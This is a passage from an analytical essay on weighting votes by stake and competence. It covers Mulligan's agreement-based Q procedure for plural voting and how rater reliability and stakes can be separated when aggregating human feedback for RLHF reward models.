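This matches stake weighting only if everyone's total stake is the same. Suppose the four housemates face a third decision instead of the boiler, with the same stakes as the ramp. Jon then has 6 units at stake in each of the two decisions, and each of the others has 1. Stake weights would let him decide both, for an average total of 15 units. Equal budgets yield about 12.4, whether he splits his votes or puts both on one decision. That is the same as with one ordinary vote per person on each decision, so the budget gives this group no advantage. A lodger with a tenth of a unit at stake in the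 ramp and nothing in the other decision could put two votes on the ramp, twice as many as Jon if he splits his.

Evidence from real issues may not show this loss. In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) asked 647 Californians about four propositions prepared for the state's 2016 ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teachers' tenure and public bonds. Respondents divided 100 points among the four to show how important each was to them. About half then got one bonus vote to use on any proposition, and the rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting. Neither method changed any of the four outcomes. Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers. With bonus votes, the electorates captured on average 85 percent of the possible gain over deciding at random, compared with 71 percent for majority rule. With quadratic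 voting, they captured 98 percent, compared with 94 percent for majority rule. None of these differences was statistically significant.

These figures measure welfare in points, and everyone had 100. A relative of an undocumented immigrant, with a lot at stake in several of the propositions, would count for no more in total than someone who hardly cared about any of them. Casella and Sanchez note that the points show only how strongly a person felt about each of the four propositions relative to the others. The study therefore can't show how much welfare is lost under equal budgets when some people have more at stake than others in every proposition.

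Other voters could make up for some of that loss by taking Jon's stake into account. In *Proportionality in its place*, Tanasoca (2025) proposes that, instead of weighting votes, citizens should weigh everyone's claims in their own deliberation before voting, in proportion to how much the decision affects each person. The housemates would then vote for whichever option they thought had the larger total benefit, a question that has the same answer for all of them. But each would have to estimate Jon's stake and judge which option was better for him, and those who did this well would have a claim to more weight on grounds of competence.

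## Scoring voters by their agreement with others: a plural voting proposal

Weighting votes by competence requires an estimate of each voter's competence, but in politics there is usually no list of right answers to score people against. In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Thomas Mulligan (2018) proposes estimating a voter's competence by comparing her past votes with everybody else's. He would extend the vote as widely as possible and weight each ballot by the log-odds of the voter's competence. He sees this as a modern form of Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He rejects voting exams because nobody knows which questions would identify good voters, and because having to sit an exam would keep people away from the polls. He considers education a better guide, but still a rough one.

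### How agreement can reveal accuracy

Suppose Nora, Otto and Petra vote on a long series of yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer, and err independently. Two voters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so voters with competences p and q agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

(2p − 1)(2q − 1),

which is the product of their accuracy margins.

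Say Nora and Otto agree on 74 percent of the questions, Nora and Petra on 58 percent, and Otto and Petra on 56 percent. The products of each pair's margins are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of Nora's margin, 0.48 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64. Her margin is therefore 0.8 and her competence is 0.9. The same method gives a competence of 0.8 for Otto and 0.6 for Petra, without requiring the right answer to any question.

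However, −0.8 also squares to 0.64, so competences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement, with every answer reversed. Choosing between the two solutions requires a further assumption.

Mulligan relies on a procedure called Q, which can handle any number of voters and gaps in their records. Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, describe it as follows:

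1. Give every voter a provisional competence, such as 0.6.
2. For each past issue, use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each option is to have been right, given the votes and the provisional competences.
3. Replace each voter's competence with the average probability that her choices were right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

An older method scores voters only once, by comparing each with the majority. The result can be inconsistent, because the new weights may reverse some of the majority decisions used to compute the scores. Q repeats the comparison until the scores and the decisions are consistent.

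Mulligan tests the proposal in eleven simulated elections with seven imaginary voters, whose competences are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.9. A simple majority picks the right option in six of the elections. Starting from 0.6 for every voter, Q puts the two weakest voters at 0.36 and 0.18, the two who are no better than a coin toss at 0.45 and 0.63, the next two at 0.72 and 0.81, and the best voter at 0.99. Weighting votes by the log-odds of these estimates picks the right option in all eleven.

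In this run the last voter happened to be right every time. Q in effect identified her as the best voter and scored the others by their agreement with her, since each of their estimates is almost exactly the share of elections in which that person voted as she did. That is impressive, but it is one small example, and the estimates are tested on the same elections that produced them. The last voter's weight of 4.60 is also about twice what it should be because, as noted earlier, perfect scores on short records inflate log-odds weights.

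### What Q needs

The better evidence comes from simulations by Baharad and colleagues, who drew voters' competences from the whole range between 0 and 1. In large groups with 100 past issues, a simple majority was right about 69 percent of the time, weighting voters by a single comparison with the majority was right about 90 percent of the time, and Q was right about 94 percent of the time. With only ten past issues, Q was right about 84 percent of the time. Past votes are therefore very informative here, though the single comparison provides most of the improvement.

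Most of Q's remaining errors occurred when it settled on the mirror-image solution, which gets every issue wrong. To rule that solution out, Baharad and colleagues assume that a unanimous vote is more likely to be right than wrong, or equivalently that the true log-odds weights sum to more than zero. This is a weak assumption. Mulligan thinks that if 130 million votes for A and none for B aren't evidence for A, no form of voting will lead to good decisions.

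The other assumptions are stronger. Each voter must have the same competence on every issue in the record, voters' errors must be independent, and the same option must be right for everyone. Suppose three voters take their opinions from the same newspaper, which is right 60 percent of the time, and two others judge independently with a competence of 0.9. Q converges to a competence of 1 for the three and 0.58 for the other two. The group is then right 60 percent of the time, as it would be with equal votes, but the estimates imply that it is always right.

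Negative weights are another difficulty. Mulligan says that setting the least able voter's weight to 1 and scaling up the others would give everybody at least one vote, as Mill wanted. This works only if everyone is right more than half the time. In his own example, Q gives three of the seven voters negative weights, and no scaling that preserves the rule can make those weights positive. If they are raised to zero, the last voter outweighs the remaining three combined and decides every election alone.

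The scheme would also require the electoral authority to record how each person voted. Mulligan accepts this drawback and notes that Mill had doubts about the secret ballot too. But the weights could stay confidential, and almost nobody could work out their own, so the scheme would avoid the public ranking of adults that Brighouse and Fleurbaey object to. Mulligan says he has no idea whether it would beat equal votes in practice, and that only a trial could settle it.

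### Seven voters with two sets of interests

Suppose that seven voters know their own interests perfectly and vote accordingly. Four of them have one set of interests and three have another, and the two groups agree on half the issues. Every voter has a competence of 1 when measured against her own interests. A method that treats the majority's view as the truth gives each of the four a score of 100 percent and each of the three 50 percent. The log-odds weight for 50 percent is zero, so the three lose their votes.

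Q reaches the same result in three rounds.

| | Each of the four | Each of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Round 1 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Round 2 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Round 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the groups disagree on every issue, the estimates go to 1 and 0. The three then have negative weights, so their votes count for the side they oppose. In both cases the calculation counts a difference in interests as an error.

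This makes no difference to the outcome when the four vote together, because they would also win with equal votes. But it can when they split. Suppose one of the four joins the three on a new issue. That group wins four to three with equal votes, but loses three to one if the three have no weight. The scoring also matters for any rule that multiplies competence by stake. If each of the three had 10 units at stake and each of the four had 1, stake weights alone would favour the three by 30 to 4, but a competence weight of zero would reduce their 30 to zero.

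Q's starting values determine the outcome in this example, although Mulligan says they have almost no effect and could reflect voters' education. If the three are better educated and start at 0.65, while the four start at 0.55, Q ends with the three at 1 and the four at 0.5. All seven are equally competent, yet Q gives all the power to one group or the other. This counts against Mulligan's suggestion that Q could test whether citizens are equally competent because it would then lead to equal votes.

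Three independent voters with a competence of 0.5 would all vote alike on only a quarter of the issues, but these three vote alike on all of them, so the model doesn't fit. We can't tell why from the voting record, because it would look the same whether the three share an interest or all read the same unreliable newspaper.

Baharad and colleagues mainly have in mind repeated decisions by committees and experts, but they suggest that Q could also be used to find a compromise between people with conflicting values. The example of the seven voters shows why that is a bad idea. Using Q this way would also give people a reason to vote dishonestly, since one of the three could vote with the four on matters she hardly cares about to gain weight on the matters she does care about.

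### Disputes with a shared answer

Mulligan would reply that politics is seldom like this. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, he argues that most, perhaps all, political disputes are about questions that the participants believe have a right answer. He says that people who oppose a carbon tax usually doubt that the climate is changing, rather than believing that it is changing and should be left alone. Even the question of which side of the road to drive on may have a right answer, if one side leads to fewer accidents. He also cites research suggesting that citizens vote more for what they think is good for the country than for their own advantage.

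He has a strong case where this is true. A committee that sets interest rates every month, with an agreed target and members who report their honest opinions, nearly satisfies Q's assumptions. Its members have no good reason to insist on equal votes if some of them judge better than others, and a long record of votes may be the only evidence of who those members are.

But even when a question has a right answer, people's votes may not be evidence of it. Mulligan imagines a city choosing between renovating its libraries and founding a ballet company. If the residents agree to choose whatever will make the city happier, he says, one option is correct, and a simple majority may miss it because the ballet's fans would enjoy it more than readers would enjoy the libraries. Suppose that 60 readers would gain 1 unit of happiness each from the libraries and 40 fans would gain 3 each from the ballet.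 The ballet is the correct choice, because it would add 120 units and the libraries only 60. But if everyone votes for what they would enjoy more themselves, the libraries win, and after a series of similar decisions Q would give the fans lower scores even though they voted for the better option. Q would work only if people voted for what they thought would make the city happier.

Mulligan adds that voters need to share only a very thin goal, such as justice. They may then share a goal in name, but two groups with opposed ideas of justice would produce the same voting record as two groups with opposed interests. He accepts that his approach fails where there are several values and no rational way to rank them.

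### Asking people to rate one another

A group could ask people directly who judges well. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) studies judges who score a separate set of experts. Each judge estimates an expert's competence by how often she expects to agree with the expert, then converts the estimate into a log-odds score. The expert's weight is the average of the judges' scores. The paper also mentions an earlier suggestion that experts could rate each other.

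A fallible judge underrates good experts, because some of the disagreements are her own mistakes. A judge with a competence of 0.6 rates an expert with a competence of 0.9 at only 0.58. When judges are this weak, their scores are nearly proportional to the experts' accuracy margins, so the group ends up with accuracy-margin weights instead of log-odds weights. This can make little difference to the group's accuracy. For five experts with competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, such a judge's weights make the group right 89.8 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for the best weights and 82 percent for equal votes. Abramowitz and Mattei also prove that the average scores can equal the best weights even if no single judge gets them right, provided that the judges' errors cancel out in a particular way. They admit that this condition may be unrealistic.

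When voters' interests are divided, ratings based on agreement have the same flaw as Q. Suppose the seven voters are split into groups of four and three that agree with each other on half the issues, and voters rate each other at 0.99 within their own group and 0.5 across groups. Each voter in the larger group then gets an average score of 2.30 from the other six voters, and each voter in the smaller group gets 1.53. These scores measure only how many other people share a voter's interests.

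### Test questions with known answers

Scoring voters on test questions avoids this problem, because their answers are compared with the facts and not with each other's answers. If the seven voters are equally well informed, they get equal weights, however often they disagree.

Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes a separate test for each decision. Participants write multiple-choice questions on the topic and review each other's questions for accuracy, clarity and bias. Each participant then answers questions she neither wrote nor reviewed. Wrong answers lose marks, so guessing earns nothing on average, but nobody's score can fall below a small positive minimum. Under the simplest version, a person's weight is her score as a share of the maximum, so everyone has some influence and nobody's weight exceeds 1. A good score on one topic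 does not count toward a person's weight on the next.

Manfredi proves that if voters differ in competence, any bounded weights that rise with competence increase the right option's average lead over the wrong one. In his calculations for 501 voters, the gains were largest when average competence was close to one half. These results treat weights as a function of competence and don't simulate the test itself. He also leaves out the possibility that people manipulate the questions. For example, a majority that writes and reviews most of the questions could favour topics its own members know.

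Another version uses log-odds weights with a cap, but the marking scheme can give an informed voter a negative weight. On a test of ten questions with four options each, where a wrong answer loses a third of a point, a person who gets six right scores 6 − 4/3 = 4.67 out of 10. That is under half, so her weight is slightly negative, although she knows far more than someone who guesses. If the minimum score is low, a guesser's vote would count heavily against the side she chose, when it should have no weight.

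Any test also measures knowledge, which isn't the same as the chance of voting for the right option. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, compare this with statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still be at higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to those already in danger. Similarly, knowledge may improve each person's vote even if the people who acquire it have other traits that make their votes worse. Sugar growers would probably do best in a test on sugar tariffs, and their extra weight would mostly support the tariff. Ingham and Wiens argue against limiting the vote to people who pass a test, but the same bias would affect weights. They think the bias is usually harmless in technical matters, such as choosing between two bridge designs, where little besides engineering knowledge affects the choice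 and experts can declare conflicts of interest.

### Sorting voters by interest first

A group can keep Q if it first sorts voters by interest and runs Q within each set. Every voter in the set of four and the set of three then gets a competence of 1. The two-group formula derived earlier gives each set its full stake, so the four win a disputed issue by 4 to 3 if everyone has the same stake, and the three win by 30 to 4 if each of them has ten times as much at stake.

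This requires somebody to decide who belongs in which set, and the answer can change from one issue to the next. Small sets also provide little evidence. If a set contains two people who disagree on 30 percent of issues, their votes don't show which of them is wrong more often. Sorting people by their past votes leads to the opposite mistake from Q's, because a voter who often misjudges an interest she shares with others may appear to have a different one. With enough sets, every error could be mistaken for a difference in interests.

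### Competence weights for factual questions only

The seven households with the dry well could vote first on whether a deeper shaft would strike water, with votes weighted by competence, and then on what to do, with votes weighted by stake. Only votes of the first kind would enter anyone's record, so nobody would lose weight for wanting something different from her neighbours. The answer to a factual question like this sometimes becomes known later, and the households could then score people against it instead of using Q.

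Splitting decisions in this way also has drawbacks. Whoever decides which questions are factual has some control over the result. Voters have shorter records on each separate subject, and Q was much less accurate in simulations with ten issues than with a hundred. Voters can also anticipate the policies that a factual finding will lead to. A coal miner who expects a carbon tax if voters find that the climate is changing has a reason to vote that it isn't, whatever he believes. If he does, his vote on the facts again reflects his interests.

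## Human feedback for AI systems: reliable raters and affected groups

Developers of AI systems also have to decide how much each person's judgment should count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters or annotators pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score, or reward, that tends to be higher for answers people prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce high-reward answers more often, without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). In the standard model, a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability σ(r_a − r_b), where r_a and r_b are their rewards and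 σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

### Reliability as a voting weight

The standard model treats all raters alike. To allow for differences in care and expertise, several researchers give each rater i a reliability parameter β_i, so that she prefers a to b with probability

σ(β_i(r_a − r_b)).

If a's reward is higher by 1, a rater with β = 2 picks a with probability 0.88, a rater with β = 0.5 picks it with probability 0.62, and a rater with β = 0 picks it with probability 0.5.

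Rater i's log-odds of choosing a are β_i times the reward gap. Since the gap is the same for all raters, log-odds weights are proportional to β, and weighting raters by β is equivalent to the competence rule. One rater with β = 2 outvotes three dissenters with β = 0.5 by 2 to 1.5, and a fourth dissenter would produce a tie. Competence depends on how close the two answers are. With a gap of 0.1, the same two kinds of rater are right 55 and 51 percent of the time, but the ratio of their log-odds is still four to one.

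Fitting the reward model leads to the same rule. Let d be the gap r_a − r_b for one pair of answers. The usual method picks the d that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximizing

sum of log σ(β_i d) over raters who chose a + sum of log σ(−β_i d) over raters who chose b.

This curve has a single peak, and its slope at d = 0 is half the difference between the two sides' total β. If every β is positive, the fitted gap is therefore positive exactly when the raters who chose a have the larger total β.

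A reward model also has to learn how large the gap is, and the most reliable rater isn't always the best one to ask. Fisher information measures how much one choice is expected to reveal about the gap. Here it is β²p(1 − p), where p is the rater's probability of choosing a.

| Reward gap | Information from a rater with β = 2 | Information from a rater with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
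| 1 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

When the gap is 3, the careful rater picks answer a 99.8 percent of the time, so her choice shows which answer is better but hardly anything about how much better. The other rater picks answer a 82 percent of the time, and that frequency varies noticeably with the size of the gap. Some methods that Liu and colleagues survey therefore choose the question and the rater together.

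### Estimating reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a procedure much like Mulligan's Q to estimate how reliable each rater is, then gives more weight in training to labels that reliable raters support. Because the procedure assumes a single true preference, it can treat a minority's different interests as errors, as other agreement scores do.

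Developers may also be able to predict reliability from what they know about a rater. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, treat β as a function of background information, such as age or gender, and estimate this function together with the rewards. They allow β to be negative for raters who tend to prefer the worse answer. Some indirect evidence suggests that demographic information won't help much. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied how 1,394 people scored chatbots' answers on a scale from 0 to 100. People differed a good deal, but of six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation in people's baseline scores. However, the study tested how people use a rating scale, not how reliably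 they compare answers.

One number per rater may not be enough, since someone can be reliable about medicine but careless about poetry. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that vary β with the rater's expertise, the kind of feedback or the difficulty of the comparison. It proposes letting β also depend on the particular responses, so that training can give less weight to comparisons that a cognitive bias may have distorted.

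### Raters who want different things

All these methods lose their justification if there is no single correct reward for raters to judge. Standard training then still gives each answer one score, but that score is a compromise between people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this training ranks answers by how often raters prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule.

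This rule can fail to select the answer with the highest average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three equally large groups value summaries of different lengths as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
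| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it beats each of the others in 50.3 percent of comparisons, so standard training ranks it first. The third group's slight preference for it counts for more than it should, because no one can choose an answer with a probability above 1, however strongly they prefer it.

Shirali and colleagues ask how a developer could combine the groups' rewards into one. They require the resulting ranking to be the same for every set of rewards that fits the observed choices, and prove that under mild conditions only a weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, meets this requirement. They consider the plain average over people the natural choice and say that unequal weights would need strong justification. They also prove that nobody can learn this average from anonymous comparisons.

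### Careful or strongly affected

When people have separate interests, a rater's stake in a choice between two answers is her own reward from the first minus her own reward from the second. Her log-odds of picking the first answer are then her reliability times her stake, β_i × s_i. Only this product can be estimated from her choices, because doubling all her rewards and halving her β_i would leave every probability unchanged. A rater may therefore choose consistently because she is careful or because the choice affects her strongly.

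Suppose a city's chatbot can answer questions about a refused disability benefit with either a long answer that explains how to appeal or a short one that gives a telephone number. When asked many times which answer is better, Rosa picks the long one 88 percent of the time, and Sami picks the short one 62 percent of the time. Every row of this table fits their choices equally well.

| Rosa's β | Rosa's stake | Sami's β | Sami's stake | Better answer in total |
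|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | neither |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | long, by 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | short, by 1 |

Asking Rosa about other pairs would show that she cares, say, twice as much about appeals as about opening hours, but not whether she cares more about either one than Sami does. Dividing 100 points among four propositions, as the Californians did, doesn't allow comparisons between people either.

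A developer who gives Rosa four times Sami's weight because she is four times as consistent, measured in log-odds, may therefore be weighting by stake or by competence. The weights are stake weights if Rosa and Sami are equally reliable, and competence weights if they have equal stakes. If they differ in both, each weight is the product of competence and stake, and the developer can't tell how much each contributes.

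The problem is much milder when all raters share one reward. They then face the same reward gap on each pair, so differences in consistency must come from differences in β. Liu and colleagues (2025) still need to fix part of the reliability function in advance, because otherwise they could not distinguish it from the reward gap. With a shared reward, this mainly sets the unit of reward. But when each person has her own reward, choosing a unit for each of them decides how much each person's interests count.

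Pooling the choices loses even more information. Suppose all raters have β = 1 and a group splits evenly between two answers. Everyone might be indifferent, or a tenth of the group might gain 10 units from the first answer while the rest lose 0.22 each, for an average gain of 0.8. Halpern and colleagues survey several remedies. Under suitable assumptions, two comparisons from each rater, or one choice among three answers, can be enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. But the standard model, Bradley–Terry, assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so results that rely on it can't be used to tell whether Rosa is careful or strongly affected.

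More reliable raters would make one part of this problem worse. Halpern and colleagues show that when raters share the same β, have rewards between 0 and 1 and make one comparison each, the worst-case ratio of the best answer's total reward to the chosen answer's grows at least in proportion to β under any rule. Raters' occasional errors give some information about how strongly they prefer an answer. Without errors, their comparisons show only which answer they prefer.

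### What can separate care from stakes

One way to look for reliable raters is to ask people the same question twice and trust those who repeat their answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion to report and recommend checks of this kind. In their data, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Such checks may well identify people who answer at random, but they can't separate β from the stake. Someone who is careful but nearly indifferent will also change her answer, so the check may remove people with little at stake along with people who weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that consistent raters can be answering different questions. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who takes it to mean "emotionally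 supportive" will both be perfectly consistent.

Test questions work better if the right answer matters equally to everybody. The city could ask Rosa and Sami which of two answers adds up a bill correctly. If both pick the right one 62 percent of the time when the gap is 1, both have β = 0.5, and the second row of the table is correct. This assumes they take as much care over bills as over benefits. If Rosa has claimed the benefit herself and her β on that subject is 1, her stake is 2, not 4.

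People tend to choose faster when their preferences are stronger, so response times are a further clue. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) presents a method that combines times with choices and learns preferences between images better than methods that use choices alone. Psychologists often model a decision as evidence building up at an average rate v until it reaches a threshold h. With noise of a standard size, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2hv, and the average time is (h/v) × tanh(hv). A cautious person with h = 2 and v = 0.5 has log-odds of 2 and takes 3.05 units of time on average. A person with h = 0.5 and v = 2 has the same log-odds but takes only 0.19 units, a sixteenth as long. Times can therefore separate caution from a high rate v. But they can't show whether v is high because the person cares a lot about the choice or because they understand the subject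 well. Times also vary because people read at different speeds. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses times as a signal of preference strength and discusses the complications in interpreting them.

Developers could also ask people how strongly they feel, but two people who feel equally strongly may give different scores, such as 80 and 60 out of 100. Raj corrects for this by estimating how many points each rater adds per unit of reward. On held-out ratings, this cuts prediction error by about 9 percent compared with using one conversion for everyone. However, the correction treats a person who spreads her scores widely as someone who stretches the scale, when she may instead care more.

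The remaining source is evidence about people's lives, such as how much a family loses when it misses the deadline for an appeal. That loss doesn't depend on how anyone rates a chatbot. This evidence concerns the stake directly, but converting it into a number still requires a view about what counts as an interest.

### Three roles for annotators

Whether annotators' stakes should matter depends on why designers consult them. The philosopher Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators and explains what each implies for selecting them and combining their answers. In the *extension* role, annotators apply the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* role, they provide information about a fact or the community's opinion. In the *authority* role, their choices give designers a reason to act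 because of who the annotators are, whether or not the choices are correct.

| Role | Whom to select | How to combine answers |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers would | usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant expertise | usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about the community's views | a representative sample, or people who know those views well | the percentage on each side |
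| Authority | a random, representative sample | whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

How developers should check annotators' work also depends on the annotators' role. Comparing their answers with the designers' answer key makes sense only if the annotators are extending the designers' judgments. If the annotators are exercising authority, even agreement among them doesn't indicate quality, because people with different interests may legitimately disagree.

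Competence weights fit the evidence role best. When annotators judge whether a medical answer gives the right dose, one judgment is correct for everyone. Coyne himself mentions Condorcet's reasoning in support of a single verdict. Log-odds weights extend that reasoning by giving experts' votes more weight without excluding everyone else's.

Extension is also a shared-answer case, but the shared answer is the designers' opinion. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback. Its designers used 75 percent agreement with their own judgments as a soft cut-off for hiring annotators. A strict cut-off would be a crude competence weight, because it would exclude an annotator who agrees 74 percent of the time and count annotators who agree 75 and 95 percent of the time equally. The log-odds weights for these three annotators are 1.05, 1.10 and 2.94, respectively.

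Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because designers who remove annotators for disagreeing with them destroy the independence that authority requires. Mixing extension with evidence is also usually inconsistent, since annotators would have to follow two standards at once. He makes an exception for designers who want their system to track the facts or the community's views, because their annotators can aim at those directly. Authority and evidence combine more easily. For example, people may have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries are often right and because the jurors were chosen at random.

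Coyne advises developers to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose a role for each. Designers could extend their own taste to the chatbot's tone, experts could provide evidence about medical doses, and a representative group could have authority over whether the chatbot should take sides in political disputes. This resembles the suggestion that the households with the dry well vote separately on the facts and on what to do. Coyne acknowledges that his advice doesn't settle how much each dimension should count when they conflict, and replies that the same three roles can be used to answer that question.

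### Whether authority supports stake weights

On Coyne's account, a group of annotators has authority because it is randomly chosen or otherwise representative of the population, and because the designers have consented to be bound by it. Neither reason involves stakes, although stake weights seem to belong with authority because both give people influence for their position and not their accuracy. A random sample gives everybody the same chance of selection, which supports equal votes.

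Suppose the city has 100 claimants, who each have 20 units at stake in how the chatbot handles refused benefits, and 900 other residents, who each have 1 unit at stake. A representative panel of 100 people would have about 10 claimants. If the city drew the panel by lottery, with each person's chance proportional to their stake, it would have about 69, because claimants have 2,000 of the 2,900 units at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle favours the second panel, but that panel is not representative of the population in Coyne's sense.

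Coyne leaves some room for unequal weights. He says that the evidence and authority roles may call for extra weighting by group when a majority and a minority have very different preferences, and he lists fairness among the possible grounds of authority. A defender of stake weights could argue that fairness requires the panel to represent people in proportion to their interests rather than their numbers. Representativeness alone doesn't establish this, so the defender would need an argument like Brighouse and Fleurbaey's. The requirement of consent is also hard to reconcile with their view that people with a stake have a claim to power whether or not the chatbot's designers agree.

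### A food charity that weighted its stakeholders

One early project let the people involved choose the weights themselves. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI* (2019), worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and caterers to organizations such as food pantries. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest where each donation should go. Participants from the staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organizations each trained a model of their own priorities by comparing pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and other respects. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients and the algorithm combined the rankings by the Borda rule.

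All but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. The table gives the average weights they proposed and the number of models in each group.

| Group | Share of votes | Models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organizations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

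Participants' reasons were mostly about knowledge and involvement. They gave staff the most weight because staff run the operation and know the whole system best. Donors got the least, even from donors, because their part ends when the food leaves the building. Participants valued volunteers' experience with both donors and recipients. The closest they came to an argument from stakes was that recipient organizations' opinions matter for whether they accept the food.

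The people who eat the food probably had the most at stake, but they had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally didn't know how the service worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organizations represented their interests. Those staff shared 24 percent of the votes. The weights may have affected the result, because the charity's staff put more emphasis than the other groups on travel time and on how recently an organization had received food.

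In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the algorithm still sent food to poorer areas than the charity's dispatchers had, and over slightly shorter distances. All the groups gave some priority to need, which helps explain why the food went to poorer areas. But Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm only with human dispatchers and random choice, so we can't tell from the simulation whether stake weights would have done better.

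*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer set explicitly whose labels count. As Coyne describes it, the method models every annotator in a dataset, and the developer then decides which people or groups should determine the system's verdicts and in what proportions. The developer could fill the jury in proportion to population, expertise or stake, but the method provides no reason for choosing one over another.

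### A two-step rule

Reliability and stakes can both affect the result if they enter the calculation at different points. The rule proposed here follows the logic of the two-group formula derived earlier, but it is not from the literature.

1. Sort people into groups whose members share an interest in how the system behaves. For each group g, fit a reward r_g(x) to its own raters' comparisons, weighting raters by a β measured on test questions.
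2. Pick a reference change, such as replacing a useless answer with a complete and correct one, and scale each group's reward so that this change is worth 1. Let K_g be what the change is really worth to the whole group, including members who rated nothing. The system's reward for an answer x is then

K_1 × r_1(x) + K_2 × r_2(x) + ... , with one term for each group.

Suppose five claimants compare the long and short answers about appeals. Two with β = 2 prefer the long answer, and three with β = 0.5 prefer the short one. The short answer wins if their votes count equally, but the long answer wins by 4 to 1.5 if votes are weighted by β. The fitted gap is 0.64. If the reference change has a fitted gap of 2.13, dividing by it gives a scaled gap of 0.3. Suppose also that the other residents' raters prefer the short answer, with a scaled gap of 0.4.

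Suppose the stakes, 20 units per claimant and 1 per other resident, are the value of the reference change, so K is 2,000 for the claimants and 900 for the others. The long answer then wins, because the claimants gain 2,000 × 0.3 = 600 units from it and the others lose 900 × 0.4 = 360. If K were the number of people in each group, the short answer would win by 360 to 30.

Each group's weight changes from one pair of answers to the next, as stake weights must, but the city has to set only one number per group, because the comparisons determine how a group's stake in each pair relates to its stake in the reference change. A group's influence doesn't depend on its number of raters, so the city can recruit many claimants to learn their interests accurately without giving them extra weight. In ordinary pooled training, by contrast, every additional label from a group pulls the result towards it.

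The rule also avoids the worst of the confounding. Within a group, raters face roughly the same gaps, so differences in their consistency mostly reflect differences in reliability. Between groups, where consistency could reflect either reliability or the size of the gaps, the rule takes the scale from outside the ratings. The rule also meets Shirali and colleagues' demand for a justification. The combined reward is a weighted sum, as they require, and the unequal values of K restore the sizes that the scaling removed. If all the rewards were already in a common unit, adding them over people would give the same result.

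A gap fitted to only five raters is a rough guess. The two-group formula handled this by shrinking a group's contribution when the evidence about its interest was weak, and the city should do the same or recruit more raters. The rule works even less well if a group's members don't share an interest. For example, claimants who want to appeal may need a separate reward from claimants who only want to know when their next payment will arrive.

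### Who sets the stakes

Feedback cannot reveal the values of K, so somebody has to choose them. The raters shouldn't do it alone, because each group would gain by naming a high figure for itself. The developer has an interest too. Coyne notes that what companies' systems say can affect their reputations, and warns against developers who advertise annotators' authority while keeping control themselves. A company would be doing this if it quietly set K and then described the outcome as what the public wanted.

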